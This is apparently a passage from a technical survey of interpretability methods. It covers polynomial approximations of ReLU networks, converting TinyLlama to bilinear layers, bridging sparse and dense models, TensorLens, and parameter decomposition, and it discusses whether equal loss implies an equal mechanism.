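| −2 | 0 | −0.60 | 0.00 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.90 | 7.69 |

The line accounts for 73% of the variance in the ReLU's output and the quadratic for 97%. Both are far off at −5 and 5, but a standard normal distribution almost never produces values that far from zero, so they hardly affect the average error.

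In a whole layer, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of Gaussian variables and therefore Gaussian too. A result called Stein's lemma says that the covariance between $\text{ReLU}(y_i)$ and any layer input equals the covariance between $y_i$ and that input, multiplied by the probability $p_i$ that neuron $i$ is on. The best linear fit to the layer is then

$$W_2\,\text{diag}(p)\,W_1\,x + \text{constant}$$

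The fit replaces each entry of the ReLU layer's on/off mask with its average, which can be calculated from the weights and the mean and covariance of the inputs.

Belrose and Rigg fitted a quadratic function to a network with one hidden ReLU layer that recognises MNIST digits. They chose digits because a mixture of Gaussians imitates them so well that people struggle to tell its samples from real images. At the end of training, the quadratic explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs.

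In the first few hundred training steps, both the linear and the quadratic fit improved, so the network was at first becoming simpler. This early phase disappears if one compares output probabilities instead of explained variance. The linear fit began to worsen sharply between steps 500 and 1,000 and kept worsening until about step 4,000, while the quadratic fit stayed nearly constant. Belrose and Rigg interpret this as a period in which the network learned to use products of pixels, after it had learned to use single pixels.

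A good fit could still miss what the network relies on. To check this, they found the ten directions in pixel space that the linear fit uses and removed them from test images. Removing four brought the ReLU network's accuracy below 50%. Removing all ten, out of 784 dimensions, left it close to guessing, although people could still read the digits. As directions were removed, the network's accuracy fell by almost exactly the same amount as that of its approximations, which is better evidence than explained variance that they depend on the same directions.

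One weakness of the method for language models is that it fits rarely active neurons badly. If a neuron's input has mean −2 and variance 1, the neuron is active for 2.3% of inputs. By the same formulas, a linear fit then explains 9% of the variance and a quadratic fit explains 35%. A language model with many neurons that respond only to uncommon words would be much harder to approximate than the digit network.

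Size is another problem. MNIST images have 784 pixels, which form 307,720 different products of two, and the exact quadratic fit requires a covariance matrix with about 95 billion entries. Belrose and Rigg could not solve this for a mixture of Gaussians. Instead, they calculated the coefficients in closed form for standard normal inputs, where the matrix is diagonal, and used them as the starting point for gradient descent. They consider degree 2 the practical limit for large models, so if the best quadratic fits poorly, the method alone can do little more.

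They propose applying it to the MLPs in transformers but did not test it on a transformer. Approximating every MLP in a deep model would also introduce errors that change the inputs to later layers, possibly moving them outside the range where those layers' approximations are accurate.

### Retraining the model to remove the error

The approximation error disappears if one makes the replacement in the model itself and lets further training repair the damage. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B, a standard model with 1.1 billion weights that had been through 3 trillion tokens of training. Its MLPs use SwiGLU, whose activation function is

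$$\text{Swish}_\beta(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-\beta z}}$$

In the original model $\beta$ is 1. At $\beta=0$ the denominator is always 2, so the function is $z/2$ and the layer is bilinear.

Pearce and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0 at the start of one run and lowered it steadily from 1 to 0 during another. Both runs used a single graphics processor and about 105 million tokens of web text, or 0.0035% of the amount used to train the original model, and they ended at the same loss. Continued training improved the model further. Pearce and colleagues say the result is close to the loss they would expect from a model trained with bilinear layers from the start.

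This conversion takes little compute and makes the eigenvector decomposition exact for every MLP in a fairly large model. But TinyLlama keeps its softmax attention and normalisation, so its logits still aren't polynomials, unlike those of the Pythia models that Zimerman and colleagues converted for use with encryption. Pearce and colleagues found interpretable eigenvectors in small models that had bilinear layers throughout training. The converted model's loss doesn't measure whether its layers are as easy to interpret as those.

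The switch is also a bigger change than the small amount of retraining suggests. Setting $\beta$ to 0 changes the function's value from 3.93 to 2 at $z=4$, and from −0.07 to −2 at $z=-4$. In the second case, a gate that was nearly closed is now open with a negative sign. Training may restore the old computation in a new form, or it may produce a different one that predicts text equally well.

Removing normalisation, as researchers have done with GPT-2, is a smaller change. It makes it easier to measure how much a component contributes directly to a logit. Suppose a head adds 2 and an MLP adds 4 along the direction that raises the logit for "mind", and normalisation divides the final stream by its spread of 10. Their contributions are then 0.2 and 0.4. If removing the head's output from the final stream shrinks the spread to 8, the MLP's contribution rises to 0.5. The total then falls by only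 0.1, from 0.6 to 0.5, even though the head's measured contribution was 0.2.

Without normalisation, these direct contributions add up, and removing one changes the logit by exactly its size. Removing normalisation doesn't make indirect effects exact, because a head's output still passes through later softmaxes and activation functions. Researchers can apply the same measurement to the models with and without normalisation to see whether normalisation caused a result.

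### Coupling a sparse model to a dense one

Since deleting weights after training doesn't seem to produce simple circuits, Gao and colleagues tried to train a sparse model that follows an existing dense model layer by layer. They connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and one before each MLP. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates back. Both are linear, except that the encoder keeps only the largest values.

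Besides learning to predict text, the sparse model and the bridges have to satisfy two further conditions:

- The encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder should do the reverse.
- Hybrid models should work. The computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other, and the output should stay close to that of the dense model.

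The second condition requires that the layers of one model be able to take over from the other at every bridge. This is much stricter than requiring equal outputs, because two independent models could agree on every prediction and still represent different things halfway through.

If the coupling works, a researcher can change a node in a sparse circuit and use the decoder to make the corresponding change in the dense model. If the sparse activations change by $\delta$ and the decoder is $D$, the dense activation $x$ becomes $x + \alpha D\delta$, where $\alpha$ runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (the full change).

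Gao and colleagues report two such edits, both in a dense model with four layers. In the first, the dense model read a string that opened with a double quote, and they changed the sparse model's quote classifier to the value it has for a single quote. The dense model's probability of closing with a single quote rose steeply. In the second, the text ended in `return True`, which a newline should follow. They used a second sparse model and changed a node that distinguishes such lines from those starting with `while`. This made a colon more likely, though the effect was weaker. They call the results preliminary and the editing at least partially successful.

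The edits show that the dense model uses these directions, but not that it computes the quote type with the same few neurons and edges as the sparse model, because the bridges compare the models only between layers. A useful comparison would be a simpler edit that subtracts the dense model's average activation on double-quoted strings from its average on single-quoted ones and adds the difference to its activations. If that changed the prediction just as well, the sparse circuit would deserve less credit for the edits' success.

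Gao and colleagues suggest reducing the computation that sparse models need by training a bridged model only on a narrow kind of text that matters for safety, such as text in which a model deceives someone or refuses a request. The aim would then be to explain one important behaviour rather than the whole model.

### A linear description of one text at a time

Other researchers leave the standard model as it is and change only the description. Atad, Zimerman and colleagues (2026), in *TensorLens*, extend Elhage and colleagues' method of fixed attention patterns to every part of a transformer. They also fix the number that each normalisation step divides by, and they write an activation function as a multiplication:

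$$\phi(z) = \frac{\phi(z)}{z}\cdot z$$

With the fraction fixed, every layer is a linear map, so their composition is too. It can be written as a tensor with four indices that gives the effect of each entry of each input vector on each entry of each output vector. Together with a separate term for biases, this tensor reproduces the model's output on that text exactly. A researcher can use it to split a logit into one contribution per input token.

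For a text of 128 tokens and a width of 768, the tensor has $128^2 \times 768^2$ entries, or about 9.7 billion, and each text requires its own tensor.

Even a small change to the text can make the old tensor wrong. GELU, for example, turns an input of 1 into 0.84, so the fixed factor is 0.84. If the input rises to 1.5, the linear description gives 1.26, but GELU gives 1.40. Using the slope of the curve at 1 would have given 1.38. Atad and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the fraction for its simplicity. They prove a limit on the error for a changed input $X+\epsilon$, where $T_X$ is the tensor for $X$ and $F$ is the model:

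$$\lVert T_X(X+\epsilon) - F(X+\epsilon)\rVert \le \lVert T_X\rVert\,\lVert\epsilon\rVert + \lVert F(X+\epsilon)-F(X)\rVert$$

This guarantee is weak. Predicting that the output doesn't change at all would give an error equal to the last term, which is never larger than the limit. So the theorem doesn't show that the tensor predicts the effect of a change any better than assuming no effect.

The experiments are more encouraging. Atad and colleagues masked input tokens in order of the contribution the tensor assigned to each. In BERT, a model that reads a text in both directions, this changed the final representation more than masking the tokens that eight earlier methods ranked highest. For models that predict the next token, the tensor came first or second in each comparison. The researchers consider these results less conclusive because such models may depend so much on the last few tokens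 that the test distinguishes the methods poorly.

They also tried averaging to get a result that applies to more than one text. From three examples of a relation, such as the one between "teacher" and "school", they computed the mean tensor and applied it to new words. In the billion-weight Pythia, the mean tensor reproduced the model's own answers more often than an earlier linear method did for most relations. For the relation between an occupation and a typical age, both methods did about as badly as guessing. So only part of what a model does for a relation is roughly the same linear map for every word.

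### Splitting the weights of a standard model

Parameter decomposition looks for parts of the weights that are valid across texts. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, which the interpretability company Goodfire published in May, write each weight matrix as a sum

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^\top + \Delta$$

Each subcomponent $u_cv_c^\top$ reads one direction from the layer's input and writes one direction to its output, and $\Delta$ is whatever the sum misses. Any matrix has infinitely many such decompositions. For instance, the matrix that leaves two numbers unchanged can be either of these sums:

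$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\-\tfrac12&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}$$

If the inputs are always $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$, the first sum needs only one of its parts for each input, while the second needs both. For the inputs $(1,1)$ and $(1,-1)$, the reverse is true. To choose between decompositions, the method favors the one that needs the fewest subcomponents at each token.

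A second network estimates how important each subcomponent is for a given token, from 0 to 1. The researchers then weaken or remove the unimportant subcomponents and require the model's predictions to stay nearly the same. They do this for random combinations and for ones that an optimiser selects to disrupt the predictions most. A commenter proposed much the same test for Drori's sparse circuits, because it exposes parts that merely cancel each other out.

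They applied the method to a standard transformer with four layers and 67 million weights, including softmax attention, GELU and normalisation. Excluding the embedding and unembedding, about 10,000 subcomponents are in use, of which 205 are needed for an average token. Many respond to recognisable things, such as forms of "to be" or words for times and places. Most of those in the attention layers span several heads. The second layer uses 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, so there are 720 pairs to examine instead of 2.5 billion pairs of tokens. But the rotations that encode position still change how the pairs interact, and softmax still makes the tokens compete.

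How closely the decomposition matches the model depends on what one leaves out. All rows but the first omit $\Delta$.

| What runs | Loss | Share of the original training that reaches this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones weakened at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

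The 205 or so subcomponents that a token supposedly needs predict text about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. The match is worse under deliberately harmful combinations, where the KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.8 nats after 20 steps of optimisation and 25 after 160. Braun and colleagues argue that complete robustness would not be desirable, because with nearly 10,000 unimportant subcomponents, an optimiser can line up thousands of small effects that never coincide on real text. But they don't have an agreed threshold for how much robustness is enough.

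They also compared the method with transcoders. The method needed fewer active parts to reach a given loss when each used its usual training objective. This advantage disappeared with matched objectives, but the method still performed better when the evaluation differed from the training setup. As the dictionary grew, transcoders split features into ever narrower ones, while the method kept using about the same number of subcomponents.

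### What this leaves for simplified models to do

Someone who wants to know how a particular standard model works has good reason to prefer parameter decomposition to a simplified model, because it analyzes the standard model directly and the findings don't have to transfer from a simplified one. Sharkey, an early advocate of bilinear layers, helped develop parameter decomposition.

Simplified models are still useful for checking decomposition methods, because an ordinary transformer has no known correct decomposition to compare the results with. Braun and colleagues report that earlier versions of their method recovered known mechanisms in toy models, but those are far simpler than a language model. A small bilinear or weight-sparse language model is a harder test that still offers something to compare against. For example, one could decompose the weights of a bilinear model and compare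 the subcomponents with the eigenvectors computed from its coefficients, or see whether the method finds the few edges of a sparse circuit without using information about the task.

Polynomial models can also support statements about every input, which the other two approaches cannot. The tensor of Atad and colleagues describes one text. Braun and colleagues split the weights into parts, but activation functions and softmax still determine how those parts interact, so they trace the interactions text by text. A polynomial model's coefficients describe both the parts and their interactions. Little work has yet shown how useful this is. Tarasov and colleagues (2026) count only "a handful of very recent works" that analyse language models through such structure.

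### Does equal loss mean equal mechanism?

Reports on converted models usually give the change in loss first, but a small change, or even none, doesn't show that the model still works in the same way. Adhikari's two tiny models solved the same task perfectly with different mechanisms, and many of Drori's pruned circuits reached the target loss using a different rule from the full model's.

It is less clear whether the sparse and dense models that Gao and colleagues matched for loss use the same algorithm, because two models can reach the same loss in different ways. The dense model's circuits were much larger, but it might still follow the same algorithm as the sparse model, with each step spread over many neurons.

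Loss is also an average, and it can hide the disappearance of a whole ability. Suppose a model uses some mechanism on one token in 1,000, and conversion makes the correct answer there 100 times less likely. The average loss rises by

$$0.001 \times \ln 100 \approx 0.005 \text{ nats}$$

which is easy to overlook or to make up for with a slight improvement elsewhere. Anyone converting a model in order to study rare behaviour, such as a response to a hidden trigger, would need to test that behaviour separately.

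Interventions are more informative than loss because they show whether two models depend on the same things. In Belrose and Rigg's digit experiment, for example, removing the same directions damaged the network and its approximations equally. The hybrid runs in the bridge experiments also test the intermediate steps. A failed test of this kind is more informative than a successful one, because two models can react alike to the few changes tried but differently to others.

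The two TinyLlama runs would make a good test case because they started from the same weights and reached the same loss after being converted in different ways. Their MLPs are now bilinear, so tensor similarity can compare the functions of corresponding layers without running the models on text. High similarity would mean that both conversions produced nearly the same layers. If similarity were low, the layers might still differ only on inputs that never occur, so researchers would also want to swap single layers between the two models and measure the loss. They could test whether either version preserves the original mechanism by identifying heads and neurons with known functions in TinyLlama before the conversion and removing the same ones afterwards.
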